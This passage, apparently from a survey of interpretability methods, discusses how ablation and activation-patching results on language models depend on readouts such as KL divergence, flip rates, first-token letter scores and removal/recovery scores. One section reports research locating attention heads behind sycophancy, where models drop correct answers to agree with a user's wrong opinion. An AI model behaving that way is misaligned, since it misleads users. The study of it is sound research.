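Stolfo and colleagues checked the mechanism by mean-ablating neurons twice, once normally and once with the normalisation factor held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, both ablations had similar effects on the model's loss. For six entropy neurons, holding the factor fixed removed a substantial part of the effect, and sometimes most of it. They found entropy neurons in several model families, including Llama 2 7B.

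*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating three of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium reduced the entropy of the output (how widely the probability is spread) by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. Greedy text would rarely change after such an ablation, though sampled text would change slightly.

### Latents scored by size and by rate

Most components affect both the confidence and the ranking of tokens, in proportions that vary. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, compared the two kinds of effect for the latents of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates the residual stream as a weighted sum of learned directions:

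residual stream ≈ constant + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each latent has a fixed direction d and an activation a that varies with the text. At any given token, most activations are zero, and researchers try to interpret the few latents that are active. To ablate a latent, they subtract its term a·d from the residual stream and run the rest of the model. They usually measure the effect as the KL divergence between the next-token distributions before and after ablation.

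Part of the removed term would have reached the logits directly. Since a uniform shift of the logits changes no probability, what matters is how unevenly the direction affects different tokens. Noël uses this spread as the measure of a latent's alignment with the unembedding. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, gives the relation for small changes:

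KL divergence ≈ ½ × variance of the logit changes

The variance weights each token by its original probability. Doubling the logit changes roughly quadruples the divergence, so latents with high alignment tend to get high scores even if no answer changes. The most influential latent that Noël found mainly affects the letter "k", and its effect was twelve times that of the next latent. A flip count saturates, because a stronger effect adds nothing to the count once the answer has flipped.

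Noël calculated several readouts from the same runs of Gemma-2-2B and correlated each with alignment, using 1,500 cases.

| Readout | Correlation with alignment |
|---|---|
| KL divergence per unit of intervention size | 0.328 |
| KL divergence | 0.295 |
| Size of the change in the top token's probability | 0.232 |
| Whether the top token changed | 0.100 |

The first correlation is 3.3 times the last, but this does not mean that ablation affects confidence 3.3 times as much as it affects answers.

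Noël attributes the order of the rows to saturation but acknowledges that rare flips could also weaken the last correlation. A flip count saturates only once the answer flips, and flip rates ranged from 1.7% to 11%, so at least 89% of the ablations never reached that point. The rarity of flips alone may explain much of the gap. In an idealised case where both quantities are normally distributed and the answer flips whenever the effect passes a fixed cut-off, a correlation of 0.33 drops to 0.11 at a flip rate of 1.7% and to 0.20 at 11%. The third row is better evidence for saturation, because changes in probability are not rare, but it isn't conclusive.

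Ablation raised the probability of the top token in 46% of the measurements, making the signed change negative. Averaging signed changes lets increases and decreases cancel, so a latent can have a large effect on individual tokens but an average effect near zero. The signed change had a correlation of only 0.022 with alignment.

Dividing the KL divergence by the size of the intervention also changed Noël's results. Latents that rarely fired had about 0.7 times the effect of comparable latents from an untrained autoencoder before the division, and 1.7 times after it.

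Researchers usually ablate a latent at the token where it is most active, but that token depends on the autoencoder. Noël trained six autoencoders from the same starting point so that their latents would correspond. In Gemma-2-2B, for any two of these autoencoders, only 13.9% of corresponding latents were most active at the same token. Differences between autoencoders on particular latents accounted for an estimated 7.6% of the variance in the scores, and this estimate fell to zero when Noël measured each latent at a common token. Two published scores for the same latent may therefore differ because they were measured at different tokens.

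### What 200 prompts can show

Flip rates this low are hard to measure. If removing a component flips 2% of answers, an experiment with 200 prompts will produce four flips, give or take two, and one such experiment in 57 will produce none. Four observed flips are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 5%, and zero flips rule out only rates above roughly 1.5%.

Accuracy is an even weaker measure, because changes from wrong to right cancel changes from right to wrong, and changes from one wrong answer to another don't count. Even if all four flips turned right answers into wrong ones, the result would not pass the conventional 5% threshold, because four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. At least six flips in the same direction are needed. Finding no significant change in accuracy on 200 prompts may therefore mean only that the experiment was too small.

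Comparisons with random heads need far more data. A researcher needs about 2,300 prompts per condition for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% flip rate from a 1% flip rate. Using the same prompts in both conditions can reduce this to around 800, but only if the heads with the larger effect flip every answer that the others flip. *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing evaluations, supports paired comparisons. Error bars are still uncommon on question-and-answer benchmarks, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) observed.

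Felicio's analysis explains why an effect on every prompt can produce so few flips. For small changes that are equally likely to help or hurt the leading token,

flip rate ≈ ½ × (density of near-ties) × (average change in the gap between the top two logits)

Suppose 10% of prompts have a gap of less than one logit, spread evenly over that range. An intervention that changes the gaps by 0.4 logits on average, and is as likely to widen them as to narrow them, then flips 2% of answers. If every change narrows the gap, as might happen when a useful head is removed, the rate doubles to 4%.

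One remedy is to choose prompts on which the model is uncertain. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of reasoning models, tested head ablations on 32 problems that the intact model solved between 10% and 90% of the time. This makes changes easier to detect, but the measured effect size applies only to problems of that difficulty.

Another option is to use a graded score with a known relation to flips. Felicio tested 802 altered copies of 19 open models, produced by methods such as rounding weights, deleting small weights and removing layers. The best predictor of flips was total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all tokens. The flip rate divided by total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 in 95% of cases.

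For this kind of broad damage, readouts rarely differed in how they ordered the altered copies. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. Within one model and one set of texts, KL divergence put only 0.2% of pairs in the wrong order. Across models and texts, KL divergence misordered 10.8% of pairs, and total variation misordered 1.3%.

The relation holds because compression tends to disturb the logits much as random noise would, but removing a single component may not. In the hypothetical example of heads A and B, removing A produces a total variation of 0.15 and flips no answers, while removing B produces only 0.03 and flips half of them. Entropy neurons resemble A. Felicio did not test ablations of individual heads, so the ratio of 1.05 is at best a starting point for such ablations.

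A flip rate also does not determine accuracy. Two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B produced the same divergence and nearly the same flip rate on school mathematics problems, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

### Random heads from the same layers

An ablation effect also needs a comparison, because removing enough heads of any kind will damage a model. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares its selected heads with five random sets of the same size. Matching the size may not be enough if the selected heads are concentrated at one depth, since a random set will then include more heads from other depths. *Thought Anchors* addresses this by ablating a control set of other heads, with the same number in each layer as the selected set. The two sets had to overlap in layers where more than half the heads were selected.

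In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) show how much depth might matter. Their models had to complete abstract patterns, such as continuing AAABAAA with B. Among the heads that most resembled human brain recordings, they identified "repetition heads", which attend to repeated symbols, and "novelty heads", which attend to the odd one out.

They removed heads of each type, starting with the best matches, and compared the damage with that from removing random sets of the same size. Novelty heads appeared to matter less than average. Removing the top 800 of the 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1-70B, ranked by novelty match, lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads lowered median accuracy below 50%. Removing repetition heads did more damage than removing random ones.

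In a follow-up experiment on the same model, removing novelty heads lowered accuracy more than removing repetition heads, the reverse of the first result. Pinier and colleagues found that removing the 130 strongest repetition heads lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, while removing 130 novelty heads chosen to match their layers lowered it by 15 points. The small effect of novelty heads in the first experiment may therefore have been partly due to their position in the network. But the second experiment used different novelty heads, and 103 of the 130 came from a nearby layer because the exact one had no suitable head left. Pinier and colleagues call for layer-matched controls.

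The readouts disagreed in this experiment as well. A further control was to ablate random sets of 25 heads, a number chosen to match the repetition heads' effect on log-probability. The match was imperfect, as the random sets lowered log-probability by 0.090 on average and the repetition heads by 0.059. Yet the random sets lowered accuracy less, by an average of 3.8 points compared with 5.5. With 200 prompts, however, that gap in accuracy amounts to only three or four answers, and individual random sets lowered accuracy by between 0 and 8.5 points.

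The number of random sets used for comparison also matters. If the selected heads are no different from random ones, they will still beat all five of five random sets one time in six. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, measured how much random sets vary in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text. They forced sets of 100 heads to attend to the part of an image that showed the correct answer, then to a part that showed a wrong one, and compared the probability of the correct option. Individual layer-matched random sets scored between −0.34 and +0.84, so comparison with a single random set could make almost any selection look either very effective or useless.

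None of the twelve selections they tested clearly beat its random sets on this measure, though a pilot with a weaker intervention suggested that some might. But when they blocked the heads from attending to the image, two selections lowered the probability of the correct option by 0.116 and 0.126. The 250 random sets for each selection had an average effect close to zero, and none had as large an effect as the selection itself. Both experiments used option-restricted probability and generated no text.

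## Multiple-choice questions and the answer the model writes

Researchers often use option-restricted probability, as Kadir and Sonntag did, because it is easy to compute for multiple-choice questions. The prompt lists the options under letters and usually ends with a cue such as "Answer:". The researcher runs the model once, reads the probability of each letter as the next token and rescales these probabilities to sum to one. The letter with the highest value counts as the model's answer. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026), a study of small language models, scores letters this way because formatting, capitalisation and wordiness can all cause errors in extracting an answer from a full reply. For mathematical questions, which have no fixed list of answers, the study lets the model write a full reply and takes the last number in it as the answer.

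Scoring the letters assumes that the model is about to write one. Instruction-tuned models, trained to respond to requests in conversation, may instead begin with "Sure!" or "I". Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues call this first-token misalignment in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025). They distinguish it from first-token misinterpretation, where the reply begins with a valid letter that isn't the model's choice, as in "A possible answer could be C".

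Rescaling the probabilities of the answer options to sum to 1 hides how likely the model is to begin its reply with another word, such as "The". If A has a probability of 0.04, B 0.01 and "I" 0.60, the option-restricted probability of A is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.80. An ablation that swaps the probabilities of A and B lowers this to 0.20 and changes their logit difference from +1.39 to −1.39, but greedy text still begins with "I".

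Which option the reply ends up choosing depends on everything that follows the first token:

P(reply chooses A) = Σ P(t) · P(reply chooses A, given that it begins with t), where the sum is over every first token t.

The two letters contribute at most 0.05 to this sum, while "I" contributes up to 0.60. The first-token score is the same whether the ablated component also helps the model pick a letter after "I would choose" or matters only at the start of the reply. The written answer may well change in the first case but will mostly stay the same in the second.

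### Two studies from 2024

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the two readouts disagree in six chat models: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. They used 414 survey questions about public issues from OpinionQA, and MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. For each question, they compared the letter that had the highest first-token probability with the option chosen in the greedy reply.

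Identifying the chosen option from a written reply could itself introduce measurement error. On the survey questions, searching for a letter followed by a full stop identified the option only 55% of the time, while a model fine-tuned on hand-labelled replies did so 99% of the time.

Among the Llama 2 models, the mismatch rate on the survey questions ranged from 66.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused much of the mismatch, though many mismatches had other causes. The smallest model refused up to about half of the questions, often with sentences such as "I don't have personal opinions", but scoring the first token still yielded a letter for each of them.

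The mismatch also depended on the wording of the prompt. The loosest instruction asked the model to select one option, and the strictest told it to start its answer with a single letter. The strictest instruction reduced the mismatch in five of the six models but did not eliminate it. Showing the model a sample question that ended in "Answer: C" led to more mismatch than the strictest instruction in five of the six. With this sample, C had the highest first-token score about 85% of the time in the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32.1% under the strictest instruction, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

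The table gives results on MMLU, where models were told to answer with only a single letter. The Gemma row comes from a follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024).

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
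| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

Accuracy hides much of the disagreement between the two readouts. For Mistral 7B v0.1, they gave different answers to 15.1% of the questions, but their accuracies differed by only 0.8 points. Opposite errors cancel, as they do when an ablation is scored by accuracy. An experimenter who compared only the accuracies would wrongly conclude that the first token predicts individual replies. The text accuracy is also inexact, since the follow-up reports 43.1% for Llama 2 7B instead of 41.0%, with the same first-token accuracy.

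*Look at the Text* also tested how stable each readout is when the question changes slightly. The researchers added typos, swapped words, shuffled the options and measured the entropy of the resulting answers, which is zero if the answer never changes. When they shuffled the options, the entropy for Llama 2 7B was 1.04 by first token and 0.68 by text. For Gemma 7B it was 0.87 and 0.56. For Mistral 7B v0.2, whose replies usually matched its first-token scores, it was 0.52 by both readouts.

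They also tried scoring a later token, because Llama 2 always began with a space and Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:". This made the probability score slightly more stable, but it was still less stable than the text, so reading one position too early does not fully explain the mismatch.

However, a more stable answer is not always a better one. A model that refuses every version of a question has an entropy of zero. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, so its written answers there showed no bias towards any letter. Refusals may explain part of the advantage of written answers in the Llama 2 models.

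### Low option mass and prefilled replies

These mismatch rates are for models from 2023 and early 2024, and newer models may follow a request for a single letter more reliably. More recent work examines when the first-token score fails and how to fix it. Cappelletti and colleagues propose prefilling, in which the experimenter writes the opening words of the reply so that an option letter naturally comes next.

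Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, add a diagnostic called the option mass, which is the total probability of the options' first tokens before rescaling. In the example with "I", it is 0.05. In their prompt, they quote a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then ask the model to forecast how many of 100 readers, given only a short note about the passage, would answer correctly. The allowed forecasts are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

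In three Qwen3 models, the most probable next token was nearly always a letter, because the models had started to answer the quoted question. The median option mass in the smallest of the three was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Rescaling still turned these tiny probabilities into a normal-looking forecast, but its ROC-AUC for predicting whether a reader would succeed averaged 0.49 across the three models, no better than chance. Deleting the quoted instruction stopped letters from being the most probable token, which shows that the instruction had caused this.

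Guo and colleagues then prefilled the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". The median option mass rose above 0.999, and the ROC-AUC rose to 0.62. The forecasts were still poor, with a slightly larger squared error than a constant forecast of 50%. A high option mass means that the model is about to write one of the options, but it doesn't measure how good that choice is. A letter can also rank first when it isn't an answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct sometimes began with "A" because it was about to write something like "A clever question!".

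Conversely, a score can be informative even when its option mass is almost zero. Guo and colleagues also examined a software library that shows a model its own answer and reads the probability that the next token is "True". On general-knowledge questions, "True" and "False" had a median combined probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ in the same Qwen3 models. The raw probability of "True" ranked correct answers slightly worse than chance, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.47. Rescaling it against "False" raised the average to 0.86, nearly the same as after prefilling.

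A component's effect on option-restricted probability may also reflect a real change in what the network computes about the options, even if the model is about to write something else. The researcher then needs separate evidence that the score tracks the quantity of interest.

In longer replies, the first token may have little to do with whether the answer is right. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) examined Gemma4-31B-it, which gave its preferred first token an average probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems. Forcing the model to start with the twentieth-ranked token, which had a probability of about 3 in 10 million, hardly changed how often it solved the problem. A multiple-choice reply that reasons before naming a letter could behave similarly, though these problems weren't multiple-choice.

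### A score before or after an explanation

Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, tested whether the score changes if the model explains itself before answering. The models predict what a shopper will do, such as whether they will redeem a coupon, and the researchers check each prediction against the recorded outcome. Most of the models are versions of Qwen3.5-27B with different training on customer data. The researchers kept the model, the system prompt and the facts about the shopper the same, and varied only how they obtained the answer:

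- *Scored*: they ask for YES or NO and take the probability of YES at the first token, rescaled over the two words.
- *Generated*: the model first writes two to four sentences of reasoning. They then add the same request for YES or NO and calculate the same rescaled probability.
- *Verbal probability*: the model writes a number from 0 to 100 before giving any verdict.

The scored method ranked outcomes better than the generated one in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, by up to 14.5 points of ROC-AUC. The exception was a model with no training on customer data, for which the generated method was 2.2 points better. The gap was especially large for a model trained to write a rationale before its decision. Its ROC-AUC on the coupon task was 0.721 with the scored method and 0.584 with the generated one.

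The content of the explanation seems to be responsible, since inserting an empty reasoning block had almost no effect. In the same rationale-trained model, predictions after an explanation were also much less closely tied to the shopper's past redemption rate, the best single predictor.

Kraisingkorn and colleagues calculate that a result as lopsided as 12 out of 13 would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. This calculation treats the combinations as independent, although many share a model or a task. One of the 13 involved a commercial model whose token probabilities aren't available, so in that case they compared a number given before an explanation with a number given after it.

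The generated method's score is a probability, despite the method's name, and only the verbal method uses generated text as its score. The main result therefore compares two scores restricted to the answer options, one taken before a written explanation and one after it, and doesn't show which better predicts the word the model would write.

Their figures for one model on the coupon task show that a method can rank shoppers well and still give poor answers. The scored method had the highest ROC-AUC of the three, at 0.697, but it gave YES a mean probability of 0.759 when only 19.9% of the shoppers had redeemed a coupon. With a mean that high, more than half of the shoppers must have had scores above 0.5, and the model would answer YES for all of them if it had to choose the likelier of the two words. The verbal method ranked shoppers almost as well, with an ROC-AUC of 0.689, and its mean probability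 of YES was 0.222.

### Patching the choice of letter

None of these studies altered a component. The researchers compared readouts of intact models, some of them trained differently, or changed the prompt. Their results show that a first-token score can be a poor guide to the generated text, but showing that a component affects one and not the other would require an intervention.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, used activation patching to find where a model selects the answer letter. Their questions came from MMLU, from a test of choosing the best ending to a passage, and from a simple task in which the prompt states that corn is yellow and then asks for its colour. They made versions of each question with the correct option under different letters. They then patched the residual stream at the last token of a prompt whose answer was B into the run of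 a prompt whose answer was A, one layer at a time.

In Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, patches before layer 24 left the predicted letter unchanged, while patching layer 24 switched it to B. Wiegreffe and colleagues traced the effect to a single attention head in that layer.

They scored each patch by logits, which can reveal a component that lowers a particular option's score, and by probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which show how the option letters compare with all other tokens.

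Wiegreffe and colleagues used vocabulary projection, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream after each layer, to see how the prediction developed without intervening on the network. The last layer raised the logits of all tokens, an apparently large effect that disappeared in the probabilities. The MLPs also raised the logits of all four letters by similar amounts, while attention separated the correct letter from the others.

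Full-vocabulary probabilities also revealed a stage that rescaling over the option labels alone would hide. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle-to-late layers first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only at layer 29.

Solved examples in the prompt also had an effect that accuracy did not show. With three of them, the predicted letter took nearly all of the probability in the final layers. It took less without them, although accuracy was similar. Wiegreffe and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its letter scored highest among the four, so their accuracy measure could not detect the difference. They found the same pattern during training. Early versions of the base Olmo model already ranked the letters well on the colour task, but the chosen letter received a high probability only after much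 more training.

With three solved examples and a prompt ending in "The correct answer is:", greedy decoding would probably write the letter the patch favours. This is less safe to assume without the examples.

### When the correct option becomes the highest of four

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* also intervened on components, mainly in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The system prompt gave the model a persona, such as "a good student" or "a bad student". The researchers selected MMLU questions that the model got right with one persona and wrong with the other, then patched activations from the successful run into the unsuccessful one. The first few MLPs and some middle attention layers had the largest total effects, but only MLPs near the end had a direct effect on the output.

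One of their measures was how often a patch made the correct letter score highest among the four, ignoring all other tokens. The other was the change in the correct letter's logit minus the change in the average logit of all four, which equals three quarters of the correct letter's gain relative to the average of the three wrong letters. Neither measure can detect a change that shifts all four logits equally.

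The experiment prefills the reply with "The best answer is", so a word such as "I" is unlikely to outscore the letters. But the prefill creates another way for the score and the text to differ. The prompt asks the model to end its response with that sentence, so a model writing freely could reason first, and its choice of letter would then depend on that reasoning as well as the question. Patching an activation could change the letter after the prefilled words without changing the freely written answer, or the reverse.

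The selected questions were also unusual, making up only 272 of about 14,000 for the good and bad students. Negative personas in general lowered the probability of the correct letter by an average of 0.0027 relative to positive ones. Most of the selected questions were therefore probably near ties, on which even a small patch could put the correct letter first. The proportion of these answers that a patch corrects is weak evidence of its effect on other questions.

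### When the competing answer is a refusal

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of "I", the first token of a refusal, as well as the probabilities of the option letters. They selected hazardous-knowledge benchmark questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. Even with the options listed, the probability of "I" was about 0.5 unless the prompt asked for only a letter. That instruction reduced it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. In some experiments, steering also affects multiple-choice and open-ended answers differently.

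They then ranked attention heads by how much each directly added to the logits of the four letters, and ablated the top ten. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to between 0.64 and 0.65, while the probability of "I", the refusal token, rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers had little effect. In Qwen3-8B, the correct letter was much more resistant to ablation, and the probability of the refusal token stayed near zero.

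Epifantsev and colleagues interpret the result in Llama as refusal re-emerging when the heads that select a letter are removed. The ablation multiplied the probability of "I" by about six, which supports this interpretation, but the average was still only 0.05. With that average, "I" can have more than half of the probability on at most one prompt in ten. Most of the probability that the correct letter lost went to tokens other than "I". Greedy decoding would therefore rarely begin with a refusal.

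The first token is also only a proxy for refusal. It works well for the intact Llama model's replies to open-ended questions, where 99.5% of refusals but only 1.7% of other replies began with "I". But the ablated model was responding to a multiple-choice prompt, where "I" could also begin "I think the answer is B". Distinguishing a refusal from an answer would require the ablated model's full replies.

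## Sycophancy, evidence counting and concept reporting under patching and removal

The multiple-choice experiments used either patching or ablation. Patching tests whether a component is sufficient to restore an answer, while ablation tests whether it is necessary for the answer. Studies that use both often treat one as a check on the other, but either of two redundant heads can pass the sufficiency test and fail the necessity test, as with denoising and noising.

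### Scores for removal and recovery

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, score the two separately. They give Pythia-410M prompts with 200 symbols, each a B or a C, then 50 As and a request for one of two words, "various" or "successful". Neither word is correct. The readout y is the logit difference between the words, and the count effect is how much it changes with the number of Bs:

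Δ = mean y with 150 Bs − mean y with 50 Bs

To test removal, they zero the outputs of the chosen heads at the last token and measure the count effect again (Δ_removed). To test recovery, they replace those outputs with their average from prompts with the other count, and measure how far y moves toward its value at that count (Γ). The scores are

removal = 1 − |Δ_removed| / |Δ|

recovery = 1 − |Δ − Γ| / |Δ|

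A score of 1 means the intervention removes or reproduces the whole count effect. Unlike the usual recovery formula, this one penalises overshooting, so a patch that moves y by 2.5 times the count effect scores −0.5. An ablation that exactly reverses the count effect gets a removal score of 0, the same as one that does nothing.

The table uses an invented example to show how the scores can differ for an intervention on head A alone. Heads A and B together produce a count effect of 4 logits. Each head has the value 1 when the prompt contains 150 Bs and 0 when it contains 50, except in the last row, where head A is always 1.

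| How A and B work together | Removal | Recovery, 150 into 50 | Recovery, 50 into 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 2 logits | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The effect requires both | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B works only while A is on | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Recovery averaged over the two directions is 0.5 in each of the first three rows, although the heads are fully redundant in one row and completely dependent on each other in another. Li and colleagues therefore report the directions separately. In the last row, A only keeps B working, but removal alone would suggest that A carries the count.

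Li and colleagues also prove that removal and recovery agree if the heads' direct contributions add up and nothing later responds to the intervention. A gap between the scores therefore suggests interaction, such as redundancy among the heads or self-repair. In Pythia-410M, this additive account was a fair approximation. Across 500 sets of heads for each ordering of the symbols, the summed direct contributions correlated with the effect of ablation at 0.84 to 0.92 and with the effect of patching at 0.76 to 0.88. The agreement is much closer than Nadaf found in reward models, probably because both measures here compare the same two counts at the last token.

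### Heads that respond to a count

Li and colleagues searched for small sets of heads that scored well on removal and recovery together. They compared these with equally large sets of the heads with the biggest direct contributions to the count effect.

| Order of the symbols | Heads | Joint search: removal / recovery | Largest contributions: removal / recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 0.906 / 0.974 | 0.920 / 0.960 |
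| Cs first | 12 | 0.655 / 0.759 | 0.704 / 0.648 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 / 0.914 | 0.934 / 0.831 |
| Random | about 7 | 0.866 / 0.823 | 0.895 / 0.716 |

In every row, the heads with the largest contributions score best on removal and the jointly chosen heads score best on recovery, so a researcher who used only one score would choose a method based on which score it was. The differences are modest. Every ordering except the random one uses one fixed prompt for each count, so those rows don't measure variation between prompts. Random heads from the same layers scored below 0.08 on both measures.

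The choice of answer words matters more. When Li and colleagues kept the heads they had chosen with "various" and "successful" but measured the count effect on "cat" and "dog", removal was 0.38 and recovery 0.43. Heads chosen afresh for "cat" and "dog" scored 0.64 and 0.70, and the two sets shared only about a quarter of their heads. In a wider test of 256 word pairs and four orderings, the original heads reached a removal of 0.85 and a recovery of 0.70 in only 6% of combinations. Some of the apparent counting effect probably comes from heads that write to particular words.

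Li and colleagues then tested the model on sentences. The model reads sixteen reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and answers yes or no when asked whether one state has more support than the other. An answer counts as correct if the right word has a higher logit than the wrong one, so the readout is option accuracy. Pythia-410M got 77.2% right. The table shows the effect of intervening on eight heads.

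| Source of the eight heads | Removal | Recovery | Fall in accuracy from ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen on the reports | 0.734 | 0.766 | 15.2 points |
| Chosen on symbols, with yes and no as the answers | 0.428 | 0.463 | 8.2 points |
| Random, from the same layers | 0.059 | 0.072 | 0.8 points |

Li and colleagues chose the symbol heads without using any reports, so the effect of these heads is good evidence that symbol prompts can be used to find heads that matter for language. But they can't tell whether the heads contribute to weighing the evidence or only to writing "yes" and "no". The accuracies also have no confidence intervals.

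Ablation reduced accuracy less than the removal scores might suggest. Before ablation, the model's accuracy was 27.2 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Ablating the heads chosen on the reports removed 73% of the count effect but only 56% of that margin, presumably because the remaining 27% of the effect still favoured the right word on many prompts.

### Heads that carry a user's opinion

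Language models often abandon a correct answer when the user states a wrong one, a form of sycophancy. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it. They used MMLU questions in science, medicine and engineering, each with and without a user statement favoring a wrong option, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They prefilled the reply up to the option letter and took the letter with the highest logit of the four as the answer.

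They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the user's opinion but wrongly, in agreement with the user, when the opinion was included. Accuracy therefore starts at 100% without the opinion and 0% with it.

To find the heads, Chen and colleagues patched each head's output at the last token from the plain run into the run with the opinion, and measured how much this restored the logit difference between the two answers. A head could score well on this test just because it writes the answer letter. As a control, they patched into a prompt that had no opinion and a different letter for the correct option. In Llama, heads from layer 17 onward had an effect in both tests, so these heads probably retrieve answers in general. Some earlier heads had an effect only when the prompt contained an opinion, and Chen and colleagues call these opinion heads.

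In Llama, patching the four strongest opinion heads together reduced the rate of agreement with the user from 100% to 13.5%. The effect was less concentrated in the other models, where patching ten heads reduced the rate to 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma.

For the ablations, Chen and colleagues ranked the heads again, because zeroing a head removes its whole output, whereas patching changes only the part that differs between the two runs. The head with the strongest opinion signal might also be one that the model needs to answer the question. They therefore zeroed each head on its own and ranked the heads by the sum of the accuracy with the opinion and the accuracy without it.

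In Llama, zeroing a single head raised accuracy on prompts with an opinion by up to 44 points and lowered accuracy on plain prompts by at most 6. The corresponding figures were 16.0 and 4.9 in Mistral, and 17.8 and 5.3 in Gemma. Removing a small set of heads in the new order eliminated most of the agreement in Llama and lowered accuracy on plain prompts only slightly.

Patching and ablation agree well here, but both remove the user's opinion. The patch restores the correct answer by replacing a signal about the user's belief with activations from a run without the opinion. If two heads carried the opinion and either was enough to produce the wrong answer, patching only one would leave that answer in place, as would ablating only one. Testing whether the heads are sufficient to cause agreement with the user would require the opposite patch, from the run with the opinion into the run without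 it.

Chen and colleagues ran a patching experiment on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without listed options. They copied a head's output from a question that included a user's wrong opinion into an unrelated question, then measured the log-probability of the first question's wrong answer. Copying the output of opinion heads raised it about a fifth as much as copying the output of answer-retrieval heads. They infer that opinion heads mostly carry a pointer to the user's choice, which later heads use to look up the answer in the prompt. Patching can therefore fail to recover the answer even if the signal arrives intact, because the receiving prompt lacks what the signal points to.

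The TriviaQA questions were chosen using the model's generated answers, but the patches were scored by first-token logits. The early heads' scores had a correlation of 0.85 with their scores on MMLU. When the user only asked "Are you sure?" without naming an alternative, the correlation with scores for a stated opinion fell to 0.27. A list of "sycophancy heads" therefore depends on the kind of pressure in the prompt as well as on the intervention.

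### Ten heads and a small divergence

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, also studied Gemma-2-9B-it and got very different results. Their system prompts gave the model either a neutral persona or one of three agreeable ones (harmony-seeking, approval-seeking or conflict-avoiding). The model then responded to 948 situations involving social pressure. They ablated 96 of the model's 672 attention heads and measured the KL divergence between the next-token distributions before and after ablation.

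Ablating the ten most important heads together produced only 1.6% to 4.4% of the divergence from zeroing a full layer, depending on the persona. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, patching ten heads of the same model eliminated 77% of the agreement with the user. These percentages can't be compared directly because the tasks and units differ. Zeroing a whole layer damages everything the model is doing, so a percentage of that damage doesn't measure the share of sycophancy removed. In absolute terms, the average divergence from ablating the ten heads was 0.05 to 0.07. *ProvenAI* proves a bound under which a divergence of 0.07 can't displace a top token with a probability above 0.69. The ablation would change few first words, and its effect on the rest of the reply is unknown. Jain and colleagues had judge models rate full replies when comparing the personas, but not when ablating heads.

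Ablation singled out one head, L30H7, that six measures of where heads attend and how large their outputs are had not flagged. This supports intervening on heads instead of only observing them, but it does not show that ablation is better than patching, because the comparison did not involve patching individual heads. The score that singled out L30H7 is also hard to interpret. It divides the damage from zero ablation by the damage from mean ablation. The ratio is high when mean ablation does little damage, which suggests that the average is a good replacement for what the head does, but Jain and colleagues read a high value as a sign that the average cannot replace it.

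They also classified pairs of heads by dividing the divergence from ablating both heads by the sum of the divergences from ablating each one alone. They called pairs redundant if this ratio was well below 1 (0.16 to 0.28) and synergistic if it was above 1 (1.43 to 1.74). But if two heads were backups for the same information, the ratio would be high, because most of the damage appears only when both are ablated.

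The divergence also complicates the comparison. If one ablation changes the logits by u, the other by v, and both together by u + v, Felicio's approximation for small changes gives

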